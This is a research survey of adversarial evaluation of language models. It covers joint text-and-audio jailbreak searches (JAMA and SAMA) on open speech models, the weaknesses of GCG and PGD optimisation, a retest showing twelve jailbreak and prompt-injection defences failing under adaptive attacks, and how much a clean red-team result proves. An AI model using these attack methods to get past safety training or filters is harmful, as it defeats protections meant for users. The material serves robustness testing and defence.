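One possible design adapts the method of Zimmermann and colleagues. The builder takes a harmless question and recording, then picks a random token string and a permitted change to the waveform. The builder replaces the speech model's last layer with a small new readout and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The builder trains the readout to output "yes" when both the string and the waveform change are present and "no" when either is missing, using many other strings and waveforms as further "no" examples. If the trained readout outputs "yes" for the chosen pair, a solution exists by construction. The test involves no harmful text.

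The planted pair should come in at least two varieties, because a search by blocks can handle one far more easily than the other. In this illustration, a loss below 0.69 counts as a "yes":

| Planted problem | Neither change | Text only | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Trap | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the gradual problem, a program can improve the text and then the sound. In the trap, changing the text or the sound alone makes the result worse, but changing both together improves it, as in the earlier two-token example. A simple weighted readout can create the trap only if the model's internal numbers mix text and sound. If the two contributed separately, their effects on the readout's score would add up, so two harmful changes could not combine into a helpful one, and the builder would need a more flexible readout.

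Before using the problems, the builder would have to try a text-only search, a sound-only search and random guessing on them, each with the same budget as the joint search. If the sound-only search solves most of them, as PGD's record with pictures suggests it might, the problems don't test how well the joint search chooses tokens. The builder could then tighten the waveform limit or add the sound-only solutions to the examples of "no". The planted recording also has to work after the program saves it to a file, since rounding could destroy the solution.

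A "yes" from a new readout is a simpler target than a spoken or written phrase. For a more realistic target, the builder could train a copy of the speech model to say a rare harmless word when both changes are present, but this is harder to control. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) describes an attempt with text and images that included training examples with only one of the two triggers, to teach the model to ignore a trigger that appears alone. The text trigger alone still worked much more often than the image trigger alone, and the complete pair generally became less reliable. The builder would therefore have to check each planted pair on the finished model and discard any that text alone could solve. The team could then measure what share of the remaining pairs a joint search recovers and use that hit rate to weigh its null results, as long as the planted problems are about as hard to find as real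 failures.

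## A joint search over text and audio on four speech models, 2026

Krishnan and colleagues compared their joint search with a search over text alone and a search over sound alone, on the same models and requests. They did not test it on planted problems. The comparison shows how much the two narrower searches missed, but less about what the joint search missed. The researchers later tried a variant that used fewer resources, and the cases where it did better give some evidence of what the joint search missed.

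Earlier work on speech models had mostly optimized one input, usually the audio, and left the other unchanged. Krishnan and colleagues suspected that a model could pass such tests and still be easy to break when both inputs were optimized at once.

### The experiment

The requests came from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions. In each run, the program drew eight of the first 40 and searched for one string and one change to a recording that lowered the average loss over the eight. The researchers then added that pair to 480 instructions the search had not used and counted how often the model complied. They used Llama Guard 3, an open model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to score the answers, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

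The four models, all with open weights, were Qwen2 Audio and Qwen2.5 Omni from Alibaba, Gemma 3N from Google and Audio Flamingo 3 from Nvidia. The recordings were an audiobook reading, two telephone conversations and a piece of music. The researchers varied the number of added tokens and the length of the recording.

JAMA (Joint Audio-text Multimodal Attack) is the loop described earlier, which takes a PGD step on the waveform before each GCG step on the tokens. It starts from a random change to the sound and makes 1,000 passes, testing at most 32 strings in each. The audio and text pair with the lowest average loss is then applied to the 480 test instructions. The two comparison searches use the same settings, but one uses only added text and the other only a recording.

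### One input against two

With 16 added tokens, the text-only search succeeded on 59% of the test instructions for Qwen2.5 Omni and 90.9% for Qwen2 Audio. Gemma 3N looked far more robust, with a success rate of 3.0%, or about 14 of the 480 instructions, even with 64 tokens. The sound-only search was consistently weaker than the text-only search and had little effect on Gemma 3N.

The joint search succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as a search over one input. That range can't cover every comparison in the study, because a success rate of 90.9% can rise by a factor of 1.1 at most. On the two Qwen models, altering the audio mainly raised already high success rates towards 100%. Gemma 3N changed the most. It resisted the text search, and the audio search had little effect on it, but the joint search succeeded once the recordings were long enough.

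A red team that had run only the two separate searches on Gemma 3N could have mistaken their low rates for evidence of robustness, because the searches leave most combinations of text and sound untested. In a table with one row for each string and one column for each version of the sound, a text search with the sound fixed covers one column, and a sound search with the text fixed covers one row. With a thousand strings and a thousand sounds, the two searches together cover at most 1,999 of the million cells.

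The comparison lacks a control that pairs optimized text with an unaltered recording. The text-only search used no recording, while the joint search both gave the model a recording and altered it. Sound can matter even without optimization, since the researchers had earlier found that adding noise to hand-written text attacks raised their success on Qwen2 Audio. The control would show how much of the gain came from the search over sound. The failures are real, but without the control we can't credit all of the increase to joint optimization.

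The paper's appendix describes the experiments that went wrong. At first the joint method gave little or no improvement on Qwen2 Audio and Gemma 3N. On Gemma 3N, no number of added tokens produced a meaningful success rate until the researchers also varied the length of the recording. If they had stopped before that, the joint search would have given a null result on a model it later broke.

### Choosing the text before the sound

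During the joint runs, the loss dropped steeply at first, as it does when GCG runs alone, and then declined slowly, as it does with PGD. The researchers took this as a sign that the joint method was in effect optimizing the text first, so they built a version that does this explicitly.

This sequential version, SAMA, runs GCG for 1,000 steps with no recording and keeps the best string. It then adds the recording and runs PGD for 1,000 steps with the string fixed. It optimizes each input once and doesn't return to the string after the audio search.

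JAMA's success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than SAMA's on average. The gap narrowed as the strings grew longer, and with long strings and long recordings the two methods did about equally well. With eight tokens and four seconds of sound, SAMA needed a quarter to a sixth of the computing time, because it doesn't have to reprocess the recording for every string it tests.

The researchers gave both methods the same number of steps. In the computing time of one JAMA run, a red team could run SAMA four to six times and keep the best result. The researchers don't report whether that would close the 10-point gap.

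SAMA chooses the text before there is any sound, so it would usually fail on the planted "trap" described earlier, which only a change to both inputs can solve. But it came close to JAMA on the speech models, so most of the failures that JAMA found were probably of the gradual kind, where a string that helps without the recording still helps with it. There may be many trap-like failures that neither method reached.

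The researchers expected SAMA to be the weaker method because it has less freedom, but it sometimes did better. The clearest case was Gemma 3N with the telephone recordings, where SAMA consistently beat JAMA by 20 points at the best settings. They suspect that the text and sound updates sometimes work against each other in the joint method, but they left the question open.

SAMA's final pair has the same number of tokens as JAMA's, uses the same recording and stays within the same limit on the waveform, so JAMA could have returned any pair SAMA found. When SAMA does better, JAMA has missed a more effective attack in its own search space. Gemma 3N was also the model on which JAMA reached high success rates only with music, so at least part of the model's apparent resistance with telephone recordings was due to the search. It is unknown how much more a third method would have found.

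### Low loss on eight requests, success on 480

SAMA's wins don't prove that JAMA failed to find a lower loss. Both programs minimized the average loss on eight requests, but the researchers measured compliance on 480 others. JAMA may have reached a lower loss with a text and audio pair that fit those eight requests too closely. Krishnan and colleagues plotted loss curves for the two methods, and the final values were comparable.

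An average can also favour the wrong string. Suppose one string gives a loss of 0.75 on all eight requests, and another gives 0.1 on seven of them and 6 on the eighth. The averages are 0.75 and about 0.84, so the program keeps the first string. Yet the second string guarantees the target phrase on seven requests, because its loss there is below the 0.69 threshold explained earlier, and the first guarantees it on none. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, criticize the averaged loss on similar grounds, arguing that it can give too much weight to requests on which the model is easy to break. They also argue that a deep greedy search can overlook promising strings. Their method, which explores many short search paths and continues only the promising ones, raised success rates for several variants of GCG.

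Even on a single request, the string with the lowest loss may not be the one that works. *AmpleGCG* (2024) tracked the strings that GCG tested against a safety-trained version of Llama 2, and reported that a lower loss made success more likely, but that some strings with low losses failed and many with higher losses succeeded. In the failures, the loss was low across the whole target phrase but still high for its first token, so the model began with a refusal. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) studied a different kind of language model and reported one set of candidate prompts in which the only one that worked had the third-worst loss.

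A program can avoid this problem by ranking its results by the outcome the attack is meant to cause. In *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures and prompts that make a model use as much computation as possible. Their program uses substitute losses to choose its steps, but it measures the energy each pair consumes and returns the pair that consumes the most. Krishnan and colleagues' program saves the pair with the lowest loss, so it could have passed over a more effective one.

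Averaging over seeds also hides failures. If five runs each break a different fifth of the requests, the average success rate is 20%, but together the runs break every request. The average measures how well a typical run does. A red team that wants to know which requests the model can be made to answer should count every request that any run broke.

### At most 32 strings out of 2.4 million

When JAMA stops, it has not established even a blockwise optimum, because it has tested only a tiny share of the possible single-token swaps.

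According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen2 language models have 151,643 regular tokens and share their tokenizer with the earlier Qwen models. A string of 16 tokens therefore has 16 × 151,642 = 2,426,272 neighbours that differ in one token. JAMA tests at most 32 of them per step, so testing them all for a single string and waveform would take at least 75,821 steps, while the whole run has 1,000 steps.

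The program uses the gradient to shortlist 16 replacements for each position, or 256 swaps in all, and then tests 32 of them at random. If only one of the 256 would lower the loss, the 32 draws include it about 12% of the time. A good swap may also be missing from the shortlist.

The search covers an even smaller share of the possible changes for Gemma 3N. The model's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so there are nearly 17 million ways to change one token in a 64-token string, and each step tests about one in 520,000 of them. The 3.0% success rate from this search is a lower limit on how often text alone can break the model, and the true rate may be much higher.

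Each run tested at most 32,000 strings, compared with 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' runs. Krishnan and colleagues checked each string on eight requests, so the two designs use about the same number of model runs. They used the computation to search for a string that works for many requests instead of testing more strings. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports an improved version of GCG that used its tests about eight times as efficiently and succeeded more often.

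SAMA checks even less of the neighbourhood than JAMA, which tests some swaps at each waveform it reaches. SAMA chooses its string with no recording present and then changes only the sound, so it never tests any other string with the final waveform. It would miss a better swap even if one were among the first few candidates.

### Steps that need not settle

The audio half of the search isn't guaranteed to end at a minimum either. PGD divides the gradient by its length, so before clipping every step is equally long, however gentle the slope. Suppose the loss is d², the step length is 0.1 and the search is at d = 0.05. The next step takes it to −0.05 and the one after that back to 0.05, and it keeps jumping over the minimum at 0 unless something shortens the step. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) identifies the fixed step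 as a weakness of standard PGD and notes that a fixed step doesn't guarantee convergence even on convex problems.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of cycling on image classifiers in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. When PGD found no failure, it often ended up alternating between two points on the boundary of the permitted region, and sometimes repeated a longer loop. Their program stops when it returns to a point it has already visited, because each step depends only on the current point and the search would repeat the same loop forever. Stopping early saved up to 96% of the computation without changing the results.

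A loop of this kind proves only that one run will never find a failure, not that no failure exists. The test would also be hard to use on the speech models. Doldo and colleagues used only the sign of each gradient component, which keeps the search on a grid where exact repeats are common. Krishnan and colleagues' steps vary with the size of each component, so their search could stay near the same place without ever returning exactly to a previous point. JAMA also draws its token swaps at random, so it could revisit a pair and then take a different path.

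Adjusting the step length doesn't necessarily make the search more successful. Doldo and colleagues compared fixed steps with Auto-PGD, the adaptive method from the 2020 paper, and found that Auto-PGD often did no better and sometimes did worse.

GCG can also accept a worse string, so either update can raise the loss. These increases don't appear in the published training curves, which show only the best loss so far. JAMA stopped because it reached its 1,000-step limit, not because the search had converged.

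### Four models, one limit and four recordings

The choice of models favoured searches that use gradients. A speech model first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies are present at each moment. In many models, the software that does this conversion, called the front end, blocks the gradient or makes it useless. Krishnan and colleagues therefore chose models whose front ends could pass gradients, and rewrote some of the operations to make this possible. Their success rates are not an estimate for speech models in general. If PGD finds nothing on a model whose front end blocks gradients, the reason may be that it had no usable gradient.

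They also used only one limit on the waveform, 0.001 of full scale. Any failure within that limit is also within a larger one, so raising the limit can't make a model safer. But it can change how well the search performs. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed a larger share of the vulnerable images on networks tested at larger limits. A 10-point gap between JAMA and SAMA at one limit may be quite different at another.

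Success rates depended heavily on the recording. Music gave the highest rates in the sound-only search, and the researchers thought that the meaning of spoken words might interfere with the model's willingness to comply. Each of the four recordings defines a different search region, which extends only 0.001 in each direction. Two regions overlap only if their recordings differ by no more than 0.002 at every sample, and music and a telephone call differ by far more than that. A search that finds nothing around one recording therefore provides no direct evidence about another.

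A search over text and pictures gave the opposite result. *PBI-Attack* (2024) reports practically identical success rates from six different starting pictures on one model, and attributes the success to the search rather than the picture. It also found that the loss fell faster and further when the search could change the picture without limit. With enough freedom, a search can move far from its starting picture, which the speech search could not do with its recording.

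Sound may also be a stronger route of attack than the sound-only results suggest. In *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched over sound alone on Qwen3-Omni, a newer relative of Qwen2.5 Omni, and succeeded on 86% to 87% of requests. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Fang and colleagues optimized a separate recording for each request, while the joint study used one for all requests. They also adapted the target phrase to the model. But a red team that had only the joint study's weak sound-only results could easily conclude that sound is a weak route when the search method was at fault. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes audio as a comparatively weak link in the defences of current models.

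### Joint searches over text and pictures

Researchers have compared joint and separate searches more often on models that accept pictures. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) alternated between blocks of picture updates and blocks of token updates, and tested the result on 100 unseen requests at a time. They scored the answers by checking for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and, separately, by asking GPT-4 whether the answer fulfilled the request.

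| Model and scoring | Text only | Picture only | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, no refusal phrase | 92% | 56% | 88% |
| LLaVA-7B, GPT-4 as judge | 75% | 46% | 80% |
| MiniGPT-v2, no refusal phrase | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| MiniGPT-v2, GPT-4 as judge | 77% | 66% | 85% |

On LLaVA-7B, text alone does better under the first scoring method and the alternating search does better under the second, where it beats the better single search by a factor of at most 1.1. This is much less than the largest gains on speech models, partly because the text-only rates were already high. The alternating search also used ten added tokens, while the text-only search used 20. Wang and colleagues also tried pairing a string and a picture that they had optimized separately. When tried on other models, the pair did better than either alone, but Wang and colleagues still judged the results unsatisfactory.

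*White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a success rate of 88% with the picture alone, 92% with both picture and text, and 96% when the program optimized the picture first and then both together. The staged version also had an extra objective, so the difference between 92% and 96% can't be attributed to the order alone. Ni and colleagues' search for resource-intensive inputs was also staged, and in matched tests picture and prompt together outperformed either one alone. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that performance dropped when the researchers removed the text search, the picture search or the joint optimization.

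In these studies, using two inputs usually gives better results than using one, but they offer less guidance on whether a program should update both inputs at once or in turn. *JECA^2* (2026) uses alternating updates because simultaneous ones can become unstable when each input depends on the other. Krishnan and colleagues guessed at a similar reason for why SAMA sometimes won. However, JAMA already alternates, so alternating doesn't remove the conflict by itself.

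### Evidence on closed models

Outsiders can run JAMA and SAMA only on open models, and the inputs they find there often lose their effect on other models. *GRM* (2026) found that altered recordings usually worked best on the model they were optimized for. Recordings made for Qwen2.5 Omni were a partial exception, succeeding about 70% of the time on two other open models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier jointly optimized text-and-picture pairs as highly specific to one model. So if a transferred input fails on a closed model, a red team learns very little about whether the developer could find an input that works.

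Tests that don't use gradients show that closed models fail on speech. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026), spoken requests succeeded in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%) on GPT-4o, compared with around 2% for control recordings with the same words. The rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash was 21.2%. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compared the same type of attack in text and in speech on AdvBench. Speech raised the success rate from 44% to 58% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 86% to 89% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but lowered it from 99% to 85% on the open model Qwen2.5 Omni. These models all have stronger successors now, so the percentages are dated, but the difference in direction still means that a red team can't assume the weaker input on one model will be the weaker one on another.

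*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) found the same variation on newer closed models. It tested misleading content that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, not jailbreaks. On one benchmark, written prompts worked best against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 47%, while text shown in the video worked best against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 57%.

Switching between text and other kinds of input from one turn to the next did not consistently raise the success rate of attacks in *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which covered 11,700 evaluations of six multimodal models. Direct text requests succeeded only 3.1% of the time, and attacks that adapted over several turns did much better. *MUSE* varied how requests reached the model, whereas JAMA optimizes text and sound together, so the *MUSE* findings neither confirm nor contradict the results on Gemma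 3N. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same joint search on a closed speech model or an independent replication of the original study.

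## Twelve defences retested with stronger searches, 2025

Gemma 3N looked robust until Krishnan and colleagues changed how they searched it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in a much larger test of twelve published defences. Most of these had let through almost no attacks in their developers' own tests, but under stronger searches ten of the twelve failed at least 90% of the time on at least one model. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations.

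The retest covered text only. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, where an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other material the model reads while working for someone else.

### Four families of defence

Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the text that the model reads. Training defences train the model further on examples of attacks. Filtering defences place a separate classifier before or after the model. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check, such as testing whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text.

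| Family | Defences | Success of earlier or fixed attacks | Highest success in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 0–28% for the first two | 99%, 100%, 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 0–35% | 94%, 99%, 90%, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON, Data Sentinel | 0–23% for MELON, near zero for Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

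The third-column figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel come from the original papers. The ranges come from the retest, in which Nasr and colleagues also ran one fixed attack template against four models.

Those ranges are wide because the result depends on the model as well as the defence. The template never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it succeeded 30% of the time with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting. Evaluations can therefore credit a defence with refusals that the model would have made anyway, which *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) treats as a separate flaw.

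The new success rates also depend on the model. Seven of the defences can be added to any model, and Nasr and colleagues tested each on all four models. Their automated search reached 90% success in 14 of these 28 pairings. On GPT-5 Mini, its success ranged from 47% to 81%. They believe a larger budget would raise those figures, but they didn't test this. PIGuard held up best among the filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

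### What changed between the two evaluations

Many developers had tested their defences on fixed lists of attacks that had worked against older models. Others had run a general algorithm such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation is convincing only if it is adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows how the defence works and alters the search to counter it.

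They used three kinds of automated search, each of which proposes inputs, scores them, keeps the promising ones and repeats:

- **Gradient search.** They ran GCG as Zou and colleagues had published it, on RPO alone.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model wrote an input, saw the response and its score, and revised the input over five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions per case, and training then adjusted its weights towards whatever had scored well. It also received the section of the defence's paper that explains the method.
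- **Evolutionary search.** A language model rewrote promising earlier inputs, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.

Like the loss, these scores are only proxies for success. The reinforcement learner sometimes raised its score without actually succeeding, so the researchers checked all the attacks by hand.

The retest changed the inputs, the algorithm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The test of MELON comes closest to a controlled comparison. On Llama 3.3 70B, the evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of it.

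Testers who know how a defence works can still miss attacks that break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences for image classifiers even though the original evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks.

### Optimization failure and coverage failure

A search can miss existing failures in two ways. In an optimization failure, the region it searches contains a working input, but the search doesn't find it. In a coverage failure, every working input lies outside that region.

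If a share c of the vulnerable requests have a working input inside the search region, and the search succeeds on a share h of those requests, it breaks c × h of the vulnerable requests. When c is 0.6, doubling h from 0.5 to 1 raises the share broken from 30% to 60%. A better optimizer can't raise it further, so the team has to search outside that region to break the rest.

A fixed test set is the extreme case. Running every attack in the set searches it completely, so h is 1 and every miss is a coverage failure.

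Circuit Breakers had already provided a clear example of an attack failing because it was poorly optimized. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), earlier researchers broke both released models 100% of the time after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. Both versions of the attack alter the numbers that represent words inside the model, so the original was searching the right kind of space, but badly.

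Human expertise can also make a search more effective. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 known techniques into attacks, either at random or with expert guidance. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations qualified, compared with 385 of 500 chosen with expert guidance. But the experts did best largely in the fields where random search had also done best.

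### Why people found what the search missed

More than 500 people entered Nasr and colleagues' online competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. The competitors and the evolutionary search attacked the same models, some defended and some undefended, in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%) and missed working attacks in the other nine. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so running it longer would probably not have helped much.

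Some of the human advantage came from the number of people trying. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the search outperformed the other two. The search also had only one run per scenario, and its results varied so much between runs that Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help. Because it could in principle write any text, in some of the nine scenarios where it failed it may have missed an attack that would have worked.

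A search that keeps rewriting its best inputs can stay with a few strategies even when others are allowed, whereas a crowd of competitors starts from many different ideas. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their search's output. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training. An attacker rewarded only for success can exploit one approach repeatedly, so generating more attacks doesn't necessarily cover more approaches.

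A search with a fixed format cannot find inputs outside that format. GCG only adds a string to the request, so it cannot find an input that a person created by rewriting the request itself, and even the best possible added string might not produce a failure. The joint search on speech models has the same limit because it changes only the added tokens and the waveform. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that people, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewordings could jailbreak most leading models of the time.

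Human red-teamers also miss attacks. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report an automated search that defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a type of filter that had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming. So if either people or programs find no attack, that is weak evidence that the other would find none.

### A standard that a defence can only fail

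Nasr and colleagues propose that a defence should not be considered robust if it fails against any adaptive search, automated or human. Surviving such searches doesn't prove that a defence is robust. They don't specify how many successful attacks count as failure. PIGuard and StruQ both fail, with attack success rates of 71% and 100%, although the researchers accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

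They also regard gradient search over text as unreliable, because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They recommend methods that work directly on text instead. Their own experiments provide little evidence on this, since they tried GCG on only one defence, where it reached 96%, just below reinforcement learning's 98%. AI agents have since designed better gradient searches.

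### Cost as a form of protection

Attackers in the retest had large computing budgets because the aim was to learn whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing that would take. Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics processors.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that real attackers have limited budgets and weigh the cost of an attack against its payoff. Making attacks expensive could therefore protect a model as effectively as making them fail. The attack success rate doesn't capture this protection, because it is 100% both for a model that complies immediately and for one that complies only on the tenth attempt.

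Their measurements also show that this protection is weak. They calculated how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests. For GCG, the figure rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, from 20 to 400 trillion operations. For an attack that uses ready-made templates, it rose less than threefold, from 8 to 23 trillion. An attacker can choose the templates, so the protection should be judged by the working attack that needs the least computation.

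A single search method can rank two models in the wrong order. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B and 67% of requests to a version with extra safety training. PAIR, which has a language model rewrite the request, succeeded on 98% for the original and 75% for the safety-trained version. A red team using only GCG would have concluded that the safety training had made the model easier to break. The GCG runs were very short, with ten steps instead of the 500 that Zou and colleagues used.

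The cost of jailbreaking current models varies greatly. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with expert guidance. But they used attacks fixed in advance and deliberately excluded searches that adapt to the model's responses, so those two models had not passed the kind of test that the twelve defences failed.

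The retest's percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks, following the original papers, and chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. StruQ's 100% is for making a model produce a set phrase, while Circuit Breakers' 100% is for harmful requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes its own adaptive retest of published defences as a harder test than the original ones, "not a correction of the original papers".

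### Simpler targets for better searches

Eight months before the retest, Schwinn and colleagues had argued that researchers studying attacks were trying to measure too much at once. A typical experiment tests the search, the choice of harmful requests and the model that judges the answers, and a change to any of these can alter the result. They assumed that automated attacks were weak mainly because of weak optimizers, which researchers could improve by working on simpler problems. One proposal is a known-solution test in which a model releases a key only if it receives a particular hidden input, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

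Such a test measures optimization failures well but can't measure coverage failures, because the designer has already placed the solution inside the search space. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that success on simplified problems may create false confidence about real systems, where attackers can exploit parts that the test leaves out.

They also predicted that independent retests would become rarer because large models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. The twelve-defence study shows that such retests are still possible, at least for a group that includes researchers from three leading AI companies.

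### Defences that have held up so far

He and colleagues retested seven of the twelve defences on small models. On one model, the best attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 selected as vulnerable. The researchers then trained their own defence, RETA, against an attacker rewarded for using varied strategies. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against RETA less than 10% of the time. The result is promising for broader coverage, but it comes from RETA's own developers.

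Anthropic's newer classifiers have a stronger record against human attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. They add that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

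Other defences restrict what a system can do even if an attacker fools the model. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted material, because injected text could not change the plan in most of the scenarios they chose. They caution that this design suits only some tasks.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules. Progent cut a standard attack's average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But an attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so the 2.6% figure reflects a weak search. Using the more successful attack for each of the three applications gives an average of 4.8%. The test used one small model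 and one handwritten attack, and Progent reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%.

The simplest check, a filter in ordinary program code that inspects each response before the user sees it, has so far held up best. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while the filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

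## Calculating what a clean red-team result is worth, 2026

The output filter in that last test let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent random draws from everything an attacker might try, we could say with 95% confidence that at most about one attack in 5,000 gets through. But an adaptive attacker bases each attempt on earlier ones, so the attempts were not independent. Nobody knows how closely they resemble what other attackers would do, either.

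In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) explains how to calculate the value of a clean result once the assumptions are explicit. Kaur defends safety benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. Because Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research group of a security company, the mathematics should be checked independently. The mathematics is elementary and the main results are correct, but two of the conclusions need qualifying.

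### Three hundred clean trials

The value of a result depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. If a model fails on 1% of independent attempts, the chance that 300 attempts all come out clean is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. If the model never fails, the chance is 100%. Three hundred clean attempts are therefore about 20 times as likely under a zero failure rate as under a 1% rate, so a red team should multiply its prior odds of a zero rate against a 1% rate by about 20.

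The same trials provide almost no evidence about rare failures. A model that fails once in a million attempts would pass all 300 trials 99.97% of the time, so the factor is 1.0003. Yet an attacker who made a million independent attempts on that model would probably succeed at least once.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur compares two models that both fail sometimes, a riskier one with failure rate p and an acceptable one with the lower rate rp. In most of the examples r is 0.5, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. After n clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

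Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio of 0.1 means the result has shifted the odds tenfold towards the acceptable model. The evidential ceiling is the largest shift any single result could produce within a given testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of risk have separate ceilings. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean run gives the strongest evidence of safety, since every failure makes the riskier model more likely. The ceiling for safety is therefore 1/Λ₀ at the largest n the budget allows. Kaur reports it in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

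Using a judge that detects failures the old one missed can raise the ceiling, because the team then observes failures at a higher rate. Relabelling or averaging the same results adds no information, so it can't raise the ceiling.

To find how many trials a team needs, take logarithms. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so ln Λ₀ is about −np(1 − r). To bring the ratio down to a chosen threshold τ, the team needs roughly ln(1/τ)/(p(1 − r)) clean trials. With r at 0.5, the exact formula gives these numbers:

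| Riskier model's failure rate | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts can shift the odds tenfold when the rate in question is 1%, but shifts them by less than 3% when the rate is one in 10,000. With a budget of 100,000 trials, no clean result can shift the odds even twofold if the riskier model's rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that line, because nobody has measured the rates well. For a danger that does, the paper recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

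How much a clean result shows depends on which failure rates are compared. Three hundred clean trials in a row are 20 times as likely if the true rate is zero as if it is 1%, but only 4.5 times as likely if it is 0.5% as if it is 1%. A team that wants to rule out a given rate altogether therefore needs about half as many trials as one that wants to show the rate has halved.

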